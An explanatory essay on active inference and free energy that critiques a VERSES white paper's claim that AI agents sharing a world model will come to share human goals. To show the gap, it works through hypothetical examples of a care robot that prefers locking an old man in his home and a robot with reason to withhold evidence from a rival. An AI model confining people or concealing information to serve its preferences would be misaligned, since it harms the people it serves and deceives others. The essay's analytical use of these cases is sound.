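# Active inference and shared human-AI intelligence as a route to AI alignment

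## Active inference and the question it raises for AI alignment

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that an agent perceives, learns and acts by minimising free energy, a number that measures how badly the agent's model of the world fits what it observes. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory with many colleagues, who have used it to simulate eye movements, reading and navigation. Engineers have since begun to use it to build software agents. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the firm VERSES, proposes a network of people and machines that coordinate by sharing parts of one model of the world.

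People and machines that all minimise the same quantity may compute in the same way and still want different things. This matters because the proposal appeals to people who worry about machines with alien goals, and its appeal rests on the hope that minimising the same quantity will lead to shared goals. Two rival firms both maximise profit, but each wants the customers for itself. Whether agents of this kind resemble the rival firms depends on what goes into free energy, and in particular on where an agent's goals appear in the formulas.

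AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend it to have. Researchers distinguish this from making the system capable. A capable program could predict its owner's wishes perfectly and still work towards something else. Bostrom (2012) cautions in *The Superintelligent Will* that even someone who knew how to build a very intelligent system might not find it easy to give it a goal that respects human beings. He calls this the value-loading problem.

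That caution rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom states as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. So almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, such as counting grains of sand. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume were wrong, since a strong enough standing desire could override whatever motivation the beliefs supplied.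 The thesis concerns only which agents are possible, not which ones a given method of building them will tend to produce.

### The parts of a discrete model

When someone opens a carton of milk, whether the milk is fresh or sour is a hidden state, because they can't see it directly, and the smell is an observation. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which the temperature of a heat source is the hidden state and the sensation of warmth is the observation. A generative model is a joint probability distribution, p(o,s), over observations o and hidden states s. It specifies how probable each state is and how probable each observation is in each state. An agent can therefore use the model to predict the smell from a supposed state, or to infer the probable state from the smell.

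Much of the literature uses discrete models, in which time moves in steps and there are finitely many states, observations and actions. These are called partially observable Markov decision processes, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025), a guide to a software library for such models, sets out their standard parts and the capital letters used for them.

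| Part | What it contains | In the milk example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation, given each hidden state | Sour milk smells off 9 times in 10, fresh milk 1 time in 10 |
| B | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Milk left alone stays as it is for now; a replacement carton is fresh 98 times in 100 |
| C | Prior preferences over observations | A clean smell 0.9, an off smell 0.1 |
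| D | Beliefs about the state before any observation | Fresh 0.8, sour 0.2 |

(A fifth part, E, holds the agent's habits, and many treatments leave it out.)

C has the form of a forecast but functions as a goal. From A and D, the person would predict a clean smell with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, but C gives that smell a probability of 0.9. Da Costa and colleagues call this kind of difference an optimism bias. The agent assigns higher probability to the sensations it prefers, which makes the actions that would bring them about more plausible to it. Authors differ over whether C belongs to the generative model. Da Costa and colleagues include preferences in the model, while *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) treats them as a separate distribution given to the agent. Under either convention, two agents can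 have the same A, B and D but opposite Cs.

Experience does not normally change C. The software that Nehrer and colleagues describe can learn A, B and D from observations, but it has no procedure for learning C. Da Costa and colleagues describe a biological counterpart in humans, who are born with a preference for a body temperature of around 37°C that no amount of evidence changes.

### Perception: variational free energy

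The person opens the carton and it smells off. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state:

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

For sour milk, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The denominator p(o), the overall probability of an off smell, adds the corresponding figure for fresh milk to give 0.26. The probability that the milk is sour therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.69. The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and does not require the agent to feel anything. The off smell has a surprise of 1.35 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A clean smell, with its probability of 0.74, would have had a surprise of only 0.30 nats.

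With two states the sum is easy. A realistic model has so many combinations of states that no agent could add them all up to obtain p(o), and it needs an approximation. In variational inference the agent takes a trial belief q(s) and adjusts it until it lies as close as possible to the exact answer, p(s|o). The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) )

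It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Of course, the agent cannot compute its distance from an answer it does not have. What it can compute is variational free energy, F:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o|s)] = complexity − accuracy

E is the average over states, weighted by q(s). Complexity measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one, and accuracy measures how well the new belief accounts for the observation. By Bayes' rule, F can also be written as −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]. A KL divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise, −ln p(o), and equals it exactly when q(s) is the Bayesian posterior p(s|o).

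The milk example shows the trade-off between the two terms. If someone ignores the smell and keeps the probability of sour milk at 0.20, complexity is zero, but that belief explains the smell badly and F is 1.86 nats. Becoming certain that the milk is sour explains the smell very well but raises complexity to 1.61 nats, for a total of 1.71. The Bayesian belief of 0.69 lowers F to 1.35, which equals the surprise.

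Statisticians call p(o) the evidence for a model, because a good model gives high probability to what actually happens. Low surprise means high evidence, so Friston and colleagues describe an intelligent agent as "self-evidencing", meaning that it perceives and acts to gather evidence for its own generative model.

### Action: expected free energy

Variational free energy applies to observations that have already arrived. To plan, an agent needs a score for observations it has yet to make, and expected free energy, G, is that score. For each policy π, meaning a possible sequence of actions, the agent uses B to predict future states and A to predict what it would observe in them. It then computes

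G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ p(o|C)] + E[H[p(o|s)]] = risk + ambiguity

and favours policies for which the result is low. Risk measures how far the predicted observations depart from the preferred ones. H stands for entropy, the average surprise of a distribution, so ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the state. A dark room is ambiguous in this sense, and switching on the light removes the ambiguity.

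The same score has another common form:

G(π) = −( E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln q(s|π)] + E[ln p(o|C)] ) = −(information gain + expected log preference)

Information gain is the amount by which the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the state. Two lines suffice to show that the forms are equal, with every average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under π:

risk + ambiguity = E[ln q(o|π) − ln p(o|C)] − E[ln p(o|s)]

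= −E[ln p(o|s) − ln q(o|π)] − E[ln p(o|C)]

By Bayes' rule, p(o|s)/q(o|π) equals q(s|o,π)/q(s|π), so the average of ln p(o|s) − ln q(o|π) is the information gain. The derivation assumes that beliefs are exactly Bayesian and that preferences are over observations. Da Costa and colleagues also define risk over hidden states, which differs from risk over observations by a term they take to be small.

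We can compare two plans available before the carton is open: smelling the milk in the old carton, or replacing the carton and smelling the new milk.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Expected log preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell the old milk | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.68 | 0.43 |
| Replace it first | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.03 | −0.36 | 0.33 |

The person learns much less by replacing the carton, but this plan still scores better because it makes a clean smell much more likely. In the usual scheme, the agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to e raised to the power −G, which here gives 0.53 for the replacement and 0.47 for the old carton. Modellers can add a precision parameter that makes the agent favour the better plan more strongly. To model a person who minds the price of milk, they would add a preference about money to C, which could change the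 ranking.

The prospect of gaining information can also affect which action an agent chooses. van Oostrum and colleagues work through a standard test, a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm it is. Their agent begins with no idea where the reward lies. When the probabilities of all plans that start with the same move are added together, the agent has a 0.30 probability of going to the cue and a 0.15 probability of staying in the centre. Neither place offers a reward, so the difference comes entirely from what the agent would learn. The cue tells it which of two equally likely arms holds the reward, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. This makes going to the cue twice as likely as staying, because e^0.69 is about 2. After the agent has read the cue, it has nothing more to learn about the reward's location from entering either arm, and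 its most probable move is into the arm that holds the reward.

This curiosity depends on the model as well as the formula. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that it disappears in linear-Gaussian models, where states change linearly, all noise is Gaussian and actions only shift the state, so every plan has the same information gain. The preprint *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) restores it by letting a sensor's noise depend on where the agent is. In its worked example, an agent that stays where the sensor is accurate gains 0.55 nats of information, and one that moves away gains 0.17.

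F and G look alike, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) pairs complexity and accuracy in F with risk and ambiguity in G. But they are different quantities. F is an upper bound on surprise, while *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) points out that G does not bound it. Saying that an active inference agent minimises "one quantity" is therefore shorthand for two related ones. In the formulas above, preferences enter only through C, which appears in G but not in F.

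### A principle about persisting things and a method for building agents

Active inference has roots in Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century description of perception as unconscious inference, and in later theories of predictive coding, which held that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to correct itself. It also draws on variational free energy, which researchers first developed to get around intractable problems in statistical inference, as *A Variational Approach to Scripts* recounts. From the mid-2000s, Friston and his colleagues applied variational free energy to the brain. They came to treat action as another way of reducing it, since an agent can do so by revising its beliefs or by changing the world to match them. Early models ran in continuous time, and discrete ones followed. Neuroscientists still use the approach. *Inferential planning in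 the frontal cortex*, for instance, simulates neural activity during planning.

Friston also defends the free energy principle, a much broader claim that anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as if it minimised free energy. A thing is distinct if all influence between its inside and its outside passes through a boundary called a Markov blanket (Da Costa and colleagues give the skin as an example), and it persists if it keeps returning to a characteristic range of states. Under these conditions, its internal states can be read as encoding beliefs about what lies outside it. Friston and colleagues apply this description at every scale, "from rocks to rockstars". The "as if" means that a thing need not calculate anything to fit the description, and *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) accordingly speaks of particles that "appear to minimise expected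 free energy".

In the sense that matters for building machines, active inference is a method in which someone writes down a generative model and preferences, and an algorithm then minimises F and G. Usage is loose. Da Costa and colleagues apply the name both to the general principle and to a "process theory", a testable hypothesis about how brains might carry it out. In applied modelling, as *Resilience and active inference* notes, the term usually means the discrete models with A, B, C and D. The method differs considerably from the principle where goals are concerned, because someone has to supply a machine's preferences, whereas in the description of a persisting thing they are just the states it tends to return to.

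de Vries (2023), in *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals*, imagines an engineer who needs a four-legged robot to enter a building and switch off a valve. She can leave much of the walking and planning to free energy minimisation, and de Vries hopes that good software will spare her most of the mathematics. She still has to describe the behaviour she wants, through the generative model or at least through the robot's prior preferences. *EcoNet* (2025) follows the same recipe for a household's energy use, scoring plans by risk and ambiguity against a vector of preferences, C.

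## The 2022 white paper: from self-evidencing agents to shared intelligence

In their December 2022 white paper, Friston and colleagues had a much larger plan than De Vries's engineer, who builds one robot and supplies its preferences herself. They expected superintelligence to emerge from a worldwide network of people and machines rather than from one enormous program. All twenty authors listed VERSES as an affiliation, and the firm funded the work. *Collective Intelligence* published the journal version in early 2024.

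Their argument is spread over several sections of the paper. Put in order, its steps are these:

1. Anything that persists as a distinct thing gathers evidence for a generative model of its surroundings. In other words, it self-evidences.
2. Those surroundings nearly always include other agents, which model it in turn.
3. An agent has lower free energy when it can predict the agents around it.
4. Agents that interact therefore come to share a generative model, or at least some factors of one.
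5. Shared models supply shared narratives, and shared narratives supply shared goals.

Goals appear only in the last step. The other four concern models and predictions.

### The elephant in the dark room

Friston and colleagues illustrate the sharing of models with a story. Someone has locked you in a large dark room. You feel your way around, find what seem to be a tail, several legs and a trunk, and conclude that you are in there with an elephant. In a second version, you are in the room with five friends. Each of you feels a different part and calls out, and the group reaches the same conclusion much sooner.

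Suppose, for example, that you initially give an elephant a probability of 0.1, and that each touch finds something three times as probable if there is an elephant as if there isn't. After one touch the probability rises to 0.25, after two to 0.50, and after six to 0.99. Six people touching once each can therefore reach 0.99 in the time one person takes to reach 0.25, if their findings are independent and they report them honestly.

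Friston and colleagues say this is "not quite" one brain with twelve hands. The friends need a common set of hypotheses and a common language. A friend who had never heard of elephants would not learn much from a shout of "trunk!" Each friend also has to separate what is specific to his own position, such as where his hand is, from what is true of the room.

They don't have to want the same thing, though. A vet and an ivory poacher examining an elephant in the dark could pool their findings, and each would welcome the other's help until they could see the elephant and their goals came into conflict.

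### Messages on a factor graph

The engineering version of the story uses a factor graph. A generative model often breaks up into factors, which are smaller distributions that multiply together to give the whole. In the dark room,

p(o, what, where) = p(what) p(where) p(o | what, where)

Here "what" is the contents of the room, "where" is the position of a person's hand, and o is what the person feels. The graph has a node for each factor, and messages travel along the edges between nodes. Someone who has touched something computes a message about the contents by averaging over the positions that the hand might be in:

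m(what) = Σ p(where) p(o | what, where)

Everyone's new belief is then proportional to p(what) × m₁(what) × … × m₆(what). In the example, each message is a pair of numbers in the ratio 3 to 1.

In the planned network, each agent is a small patch of one vast graph. An agent updates its beliefs by passing messages within its patch and communicates by passing messages to other patches. This communication is possible because some factors, such as p(what), have copies in more than one patch. In principle, any agent could then see everything that any other agent observes. Each message would have to identify the factor it concerns and where it came from, so the white paper calls for a new communication standard with spatial addresses.

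An agent also has to choose which messages to attend to. In the simple case, it picks those that offer the greatest information gain. According to a footnote in the white paper, agents with preferences about their partners can form echo chambers.

"What" and "where" are facts about the room. Friston and colleagues also include preferences, C, in the generative model, so several patches could also hold copies of C, but the message passing does not require them to.

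### How well the first four steps hold up

Step 1 relies on Markov blankets, the boundaries that separate a thing from its surroundings. The hope was that they would be common in systems where each part directly influences only a few others. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, tested this in two standard models, a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (equations known for chaotic behaviour) and an Ising model (a network of interacting magnetic spins) held away from equilibrium. Sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either. In the Ising model, the systems furthest from equilibrium also tended to be furthest from having a blanket. This is awkward for a theory of living things, which are far from equilibrium. Two of the paper's four authors, Heins and Buckley, also co-wrote the white paper.

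*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), by Ramstead, Friston and others, defends the step. It argues that blankets are rare only in small, simple systems, and that the probability of finding one tends to 1 as a system grows. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) takes a middle position. It argues that direct influence and blankets have no simple relation in general, but that sparse coupling probably does produce blankets in large systems. Engineers can mostly ignore this dispute because they create a robot's boundary themselves, by fitting it with sensors and motors, and program its generative model.

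Step 2 is easy to accept for machines that work among people. Step 3 holds for variational free energy, F, but not in general for expected free energy, G. A move that an agent expected with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one that it expected with probability 0.95 has a surprise of only 0.05, so a familiar partner lowers F. Friston and colleagues compare this to two people "singing from the same hymn sheet". But an agent plans with G, which also depends on what it prefers. If a neighbour plays the drums at two every morning, his predictability raises the G of living next door, because it makes an unwanted outcome certain.

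In step 4, Friston and colleagues claim that any group of self-evidencing agents "will come to share" a model, or some of its factors, by interacting. They cite a mathematical paper by Sakthivadivel on Markov blankets in large random systems, and simulations that illustrate the effect. Simulations can show that some agents converge under conditions the modeller chose, but they can't show that every group of self-evidencing agents will.

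Later work also suggests that convergence is not automatic. In *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2024), Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, again including Friston and Ramstead, tried to describe shared goals mathematically. ("Protention" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's word for the implicit anticipation of what comes next.) They began with agents that each predict their own actions, everyone else's actions and the environment's response. Even then, they write, nothing in the formalism "pushes the agents' beliefs to be in any way compatible".

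They therefore added sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with when local pieces of data fit together into a whole, but left a testable model to future work. Two street maps of neighbouring districts fit together if they match on the streets that appear on both. Similarly, agents share a world if their models agree wherever they overlap, and where the models disagree, sheaf theory includes methods for bringing them closer. Agents may still converge in practice, but modelling one another is not enough to guarantee that they will.

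### From shared beliefs to shared goals

The white paper moves from beliefs to goals in a single sentence: "shared goals emerge from shared narratives, which are provided by shared generative models." Friston and colleagues cite one work for it, a preprint about storytelling later published as *Narrative as active inference* (Bouizegarene, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024). The article describes a familiar life story in which a person gets a job, marries, buys a house and has children. People who grow up with this story expect such a life for themselves. These expectations "become goals", and the story comes true because people act on it.

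C works that way, but most expectations do not. Two people who both expect rain do not try to cause it. A shared story produces shared goals only if it changes what each listener prefers. This step therefore needs shared preferences from the start, which the first four steps do not provide.

People with identical preferences can still come into conflict. Friston and colleagues explain an agent's preferences as its sense of how likely it is that "this would happen to me", and "me" refers to someone different in each agent. For example, two couples who both grew up hearing the story about buying a house may bid for the same house.

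The evidence for the step is also thin. Bouizegarene and colleagues mainly reinterpret existing research on memory, identity and culture. They suggest experiments but do not report running them. In one, people would predict events in their own lives, either as a narrative or in some other form, and researchers would check which predictions came true. These experiments would test whether narratives improve prediction, not whether they align goals.

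Friston and colleagues mention AI alignment by name in their discussion of ethics. They describe it as the problem of aligning our values with those of hypothetical conscious machines, and treat it as part of a broader capacity they call sympathetic intelligence. An agent with this capacity can share aspects of its model, take another's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to coordinate. These abilities would be as useful to a machine that wanted to deceive people as to one that wanted to help them.

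### A description that fits everything

Friston and colleagues extend self-evidencing "from rocks to rockstars", and they mean literal rocks. They explain in a footnote that a rock keeps track of its environment because its interior "knows" that the surroundings are well below rock's melting point.

Learning that a new machine self-evidences does not help someone find out whether it shares her goals. By Bayes' rule, a finding changes her belief only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, and both an aligned machine and a misaligned one would certainly self-evidence. Friston and colleagues also cite work showing that all canonical neural networks minimise free energy, so the principle covers the black boxes they hope to improve on. Defending step 1 by arguing that nearly every physical system has a Markov blanket does not help, because the more widely self-evidencing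 applies, the less it can reveal about any particular machine.

The best reply is that the white paper proposes machines with explicit generative models, unlike rocks, which it says are not agents. People could query these machines' beliefs, and an auditor could examine their inferences afterwards. If a machine keeps its preferences in a list called C, an inspector can read the list. That would be an advantage over a network with billions of unlabelled weights, if it held in models large enough to be useful. But this is an argument for making machines legible, and someone could accept it without any view about the physics of things that persist. The inspector would also need to know what preferences C should contain.

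### Predictability by control

Friston and colleagues write that, heuristically, maximising model evidence means "making the world as predictable as possible". A confined partner is more predictable than a free one, and a partner who has disappeared altogether is more predictable still. Confinement can also make prediction possible without much understanding, as when a farmer knows where his cows will be tonight because he has fenced the field.

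An example can test whether the formula for G favours this. A care robot looks after an old man who is at home on 8 evenings in 10. The robot can leave his door alone or lock him in. It can always see whether he is at home, so ambiguity is zero and G equals risk.

| Robot's preference for finding him at home | G if it leaves the door alone | G if it locks him in |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.99) | 0.43 | 0.01 |
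| None (0.50) | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The robot with a strong preference favours locking the door. The indifferent robot favours leaving it unlocked, because it would learn nothing new by checking on a man who cannot go out. G does not reward predictability as such, so agents of this kind do not all favour confining people. But the indifferent robot leaves the man free only because it has no preference about where he is, and people buy care robots to keep someone safe. To make a robot that prefers him to be safe and also leaves him free, the designer would have to include his freedom in C.

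Friston and colleagues could reply that their curious agents have a reason to leave people free and see what they do, but that reason weakens as the agents learn, because the value of information falls. The agent in the T-shaped maze had no more use for the cue once it had read it. An agent could also be curious about people and still confine them, as people do with animals in zoos.

A better reply draws on the white paper's remarks about individuality. Every person has had a unique life and so knows something that nobody else does. A network that made everyone alike would lose this knowledge, so it has a reason to protect people, but only while their knowledge is worth more to it than the trouble they cause.

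People use pressure to make one another predictable. Bouizegarene and colleagues argue that someone who rejects the standard story of how to live creates prediction error for everyone else, and the others may shame her into conforming. They explain in a similar way why members of minorities often accept stories that demean them. Such a story makes life more predictable whether or not it benefits the person who believes it, and those in power can exploit this.

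### The stages and their timetable

Friston and colleagues end with a roadmap. They call present-day AI S0, or systemic intelligence, meaning programs that optimise some value or cost by mapping inputs to outputs. They then describe four further stages and rate the progress of each.

| Stage | What the system can do | Theory | Proof of principle | Deployment at scale | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
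| S1: Sentient | Update beliefs, and plan for both information and preferred outcomes | Established | Established | Provisional | 6 months |
| S2: Sophisticated | Plan according to what it would come to believe after acting | Established | Established | Provisional | 1 year |
| S3: Sympathetic | Recognise the nature and dispositions of users and other machines | Established | Provisional | Provisional | 2 years |
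| S4: Shared | Coordinate with people and other S3 systems as a collective | Established | Aspirational | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means only "responsive to sensory impressions", and the white paper stresses that this is not a claim of consciousness. The white paper equates S2 with artificial general intelligence and S4, roughly, with superintelligence. The table has no starting date. If the timeline started in December 2022, S3 was due by the end of 2024 and S4 will be due by the end of 2030.

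The white paper's rating of the theory of S4 as "established" is generous. It cites four works in support, on pattern regulation in organisms, epistemic communities, collective intelligence and spin glasses (a kind of disordered magnet). The work on epistemic communities is also its source for the point about echo chambers. Models of how groups form beliefs do not show that a network of machines would adopt human goals. Even de Vries, who found the vision exciting, wrote in 2023 that the technology for it was not yet available, though he thought it was within reach.

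The name of S3 also implies more than its definition includes. A machine at this stage has a theory of mind, meaning a model of what someone else believes, wants and will do. VERSES's *Executive Summary of "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles"*, an undated page for general readers, describes this as an ability to "understand and respond to the emotions and needs of others". But a machine could recognise a need without any preference for meeting it. The same page describes S4 as a web of shared knowledge "that becomes wisdom", and omits the white paper's warnings.

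### The authors' own cautions

In the white paper, Friston and colleagues warn that a network could settle into undesirable equilibria, including ones that resemble predators and their prey. This is a serious concession, because foxes and rabbits have interacted for a very long time without coming to want the same thing. Predicting rabbits well helps a fox eat them, and the two animals may agree exactly about where the burrow is. Friston and colleagues also want to avoid an equilibrium in which the network loses a healthy diversity of perspectives, which they call a pathology of alignment. Agents in such a network might be worse off because they agree about everything.

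The white paper rejects the ant colony as a model for shared intelligence, because most of its members are replaceable copies of one another. The network it proposes must protect the individuality of people, and possibly of non-human persons, both for ethical reasons and because the network needs agents with different experience. The paper's closing example of harmony, the human body, fits this requirement poorly, because the body routinely kills its own cells for the good of the whole.

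The white paper also expresses concern about power. Its proposed network could include layers that monitor the whole and direct its attention, and the paper acknowledges that this raises the question of who would have authority over the network. It calls for a design that takes account of how vulnerable individual perspectives are and counterbalances abuses. It adds that active inference does not remove the danger of bias, because a system that learns from discriminatory data will be unfair whatever method its builders use. The paper argues that narrowly technical means cannot resolve these problems, which will probably require new social policies, government regulation and ethical norms.

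## A calculated example: one world model, two opposite preferences

According to the white paper, we can expect agents that share a model of the world to come to share goals. A small constructed example shows that the formulas also allow such agents to have opposite goals.

Two robots look after neighbouring fields that draw water from one channel. The rice robot works for a farmer who wants the fields flooded, and the sheep robot works for a shepherd who wants them dry. A gate controls the water, and a panel beside it has buttons marked "open" and "close". The electrician may have wired them the wrong way round.

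Both robots have the same world model. If the labels are right, pressing "open" gives high water with probability 0.9, and pressing "close" gives it with probability 0.1. If the labels are reversed, the probabilities swap. Each robot starts with a 0.5 probability that the labels are right. The robots differ only in C. The rice robot's C assigns 0.9 to high water and 0.1 to low water, and the sheep robot's C reverses these values.

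Each robot then sees its own clue, which is four times as probable if the labels are right as if they are reversed. Even odds become 4 to 1, so each robot believes with probability 0.80 that the labels are right. If the robots tell each other what they saw, and the clues are independent, the odds become 16 to 1 and both robots believe it with probability 0.941.

Let Q be the predicted chance of high water after pressing "open":

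Q alone = 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

Q after pooling = 0.941 × 0.9 + 0.059 × 0.1 = 0.853

After pressing "close", the chance of high water is 1 − Q. Each button gives the expected result only 9 times in 10, so either has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats, which cancels when the robot compares them. What remains is risk. For the rice robot,

risk("open") = Q ln(Q/0.9) + (1 − Q) ln((1 − Q)/0.1)

risk("close") = (1 − Q) ln((1 − Q)/0.9) + Q ln(Q/0.1)

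When we subtract the first line from the second, the terms Q ln Q and (1 − Q) ln(1 − Q) cancel as well:

G("close") − G("open") = Q ln 9 − (1 − Q) ln 9 = (2Q − 1) ln 9

The difference is 1.05 nats when the robot has only its own clue and 1.55 nats after pooling. Under softmax, the usual rule for choosing a plan, with precision set to 1, the rice robot presses "open" with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.05), or 0.742, on its own and 0.825 after pooling. For the sheep robot, the difference has the opposite sign.

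| Robot | Clues | Belief that the labels are right | G of "open" | G of "close" | Probability of pressing "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Own only | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.48 | 0.742 |
| Sheep | Own only | 0.80 | 1.48 | 0.43 | 0.258 |
| Rice | Both | 0.941 | 0.34 | 1.89 | 0.825 |
| Sheep | Both | 0.941 | 1.89 | 0.34 | 0.175 |

Sharing evidence made both robots more confident about the facts and widened the gap between their probabilities of pressing "open" from 0.48 to 0.65. If each robot chooses independently, the chance that they press opposite buttons rises from 0.62 to 0.71. For two rice robots, the chance of pressing the same button would also rise from 0.62 to 0.71. So whether pooling evidence helps agents work together or against each other depends on whether they already want the same thing or opposite things.

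A mistaken belief can even hide the conflict. Suppose the sheep robot's clue had suggested that the labels were wrong, leaving the robot with only a 0.20 probability that they were right. It would then expect "open" to lower the water and would press it with probability 0.742, as the rice robot does. When the robots compare clues, the evidence cancels out and both return to a 0.5 probability that the labels are right. The chance that they press opposite buttons rises from 0.38 to 0.50.

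The sheep robot may also have a reason to keep quiet if only the rice robot can reach the panel and has already described its clue. The sheep robot then expects high water with probability 0.67 if it says nothing and 0.73 if it shares its own clue, because sharing makes the rice robot more confident about which button to press.

The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out much of what makes cooperation possible. The robots act once and never meet again. Neither has any preference about the other's field, and they cannot take turns, dig a second channel or offer compensation. Their preferences stay fixed, whereas in some models agents learn preferences from experience. The robots already minimise free energy and agree about the facts, so they would need one of these missing features to cooperate.

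### Rewriting a reward as a preference

The robots' preferences could have been about anything, because there is a general recipe for turning a reward into a C. In reinforcement learning, a common way of building agents, the agent tries to maximise a reward, which is a number attached to each state of the world. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, convert a reward R into preferences as follows:

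C(s) = e^(βR(s)) / Σ e^(βR(s′))

The sum runs over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly reward shapes the agent's preferences. If high water earns a reward of 1, low water earns 0 and β is ln 9, the formula gives the rice robot's 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the rewards gives the sheep robot's C. In the difference (2Q − 1) ln 9, 2Q − 1 is the difference in expected reward between the two buttons, and ln 9 is β. A reward-seeking robot that chose by softmax, without using free energy, would therefore press each button with the same probability as the active inference robot.

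Da Costa and colleagues write that the translation works in both directions, so one can read the logarithm of C as a reward. Modellers do use the recipe. *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, for example, applies a softmax to an agent's possible returns and treats the result as the agent's prior beliefs about outcomes.

The two kinds of agent don't always behave alike. When an agent can see which state it is in, its expected free energy is

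G = −β × (expected reward) − (entropy of future states) + a constant

The entropy term makes the agent favour plans that could lead to several different states. Suppose one plan always leads to a state worth 0.8, and another leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0.5. The second plan has a lower average reward, 0.75, but a higher entropy, 0.69 nats compared with zero. An agent with β = 1 prefers the second plan, and one with β above about 14 prefers the first. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β grows without limit, the action sequences that minimise G also maximise expected reward. The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and how its actions change the world, and that it infers hidden states exactly.

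Even then, the standard scheme is sure to choose the best action only when it plans one step ahead. Consider a traveller who can take a taxi that arrives on time 6 times in 10, or walk to a station where one of two trains will be running. At the station he can see which train is running and board it, so he is certain to arrive on time. The standard scheme scores fixed sequences, such as "go to the station, then take train 1", and each works only half the time, so it favours the taxi. A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last decision and counts only the choice the traveller would make after seeing which train is running. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

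These conditions affect how well an agent pursues its reward but do not restrict what the reward is for. Da Costa and colleagues allow any finite reward on any state.

Researchers disagree about which theory contains the other. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) presents reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, and contrasts the "arbitrary reward functions" in one branch of reinforcement learning with an expected free energy that follows from first principles. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, is sceptical of the claim that active inference contains expected utility theory, the economist's account of rational choice. Some comparisons had used a T-shaped maze to argue that only the active inference agent would fetch the cue. Kuhn points out that if a wrong turn has a payoff of −1 and cannot be undone, guessing is worth 0 on average and fetching the cue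 first is worth 1, so an agent that maximised expected utility would fetch the cue too.

In another of Kuhn's examples, a paraglider chooses between two mountains. The first is 1 km high, and he reaches the top with probability 0.6. The second is 1.5 km high, and he reaches the top with probability 0.4. If he fails, he ends up in a chasm at height 0. An active inference agent whose preferences come from height alone is indifferent, because the average height is 0.6 km and the entropy is the same either way. An economist can describe a cautious paraglider, who picks the safer mountain, by giving each extra metre of height less value than the last. But C can include the same caution, for example if the recipe uses the square root of height instead of height itself. Kuhn also shows that an expected-utility agent with a limit on how much it can deliberate behaves exactly like an active inference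 agent when states are visible, and slightly differently when they are hidden.

*Sophisticated Inference* supports the form of expected free energy (G) from first principles, but G still requires a set of preferences (C). *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* separates an agent's beliefs about what its actions will do from the function that turns those beliefs into motivation. Expected free energy is one such function, but its form is optional because a designer can use other functions with the same beliefs.

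### The complete class theorem and the orthogonality thesis

Active inference papers also appeal to the complete class theorem, a result in statistics that goes back to Abraham Wald. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) states the theorem too broadly, claiming that for "any pair of behaviours and preferences", some prior beliefs make the behaviour Bayes optimal, meaning the best choice given those beliefs. Someone who prefers more money, and always takes £5 when he could have £10, isn't acting optimally under any belief about the weather. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022) includes the missing condition that the decision rule must be admissible. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

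*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to argue that, for a certain class of neural networks, the cost a network minimises is equivalent to variational free energy under some generative model. The theorem provides a description in terms of beliefs and costs, but no reason to prefer one cost to another.

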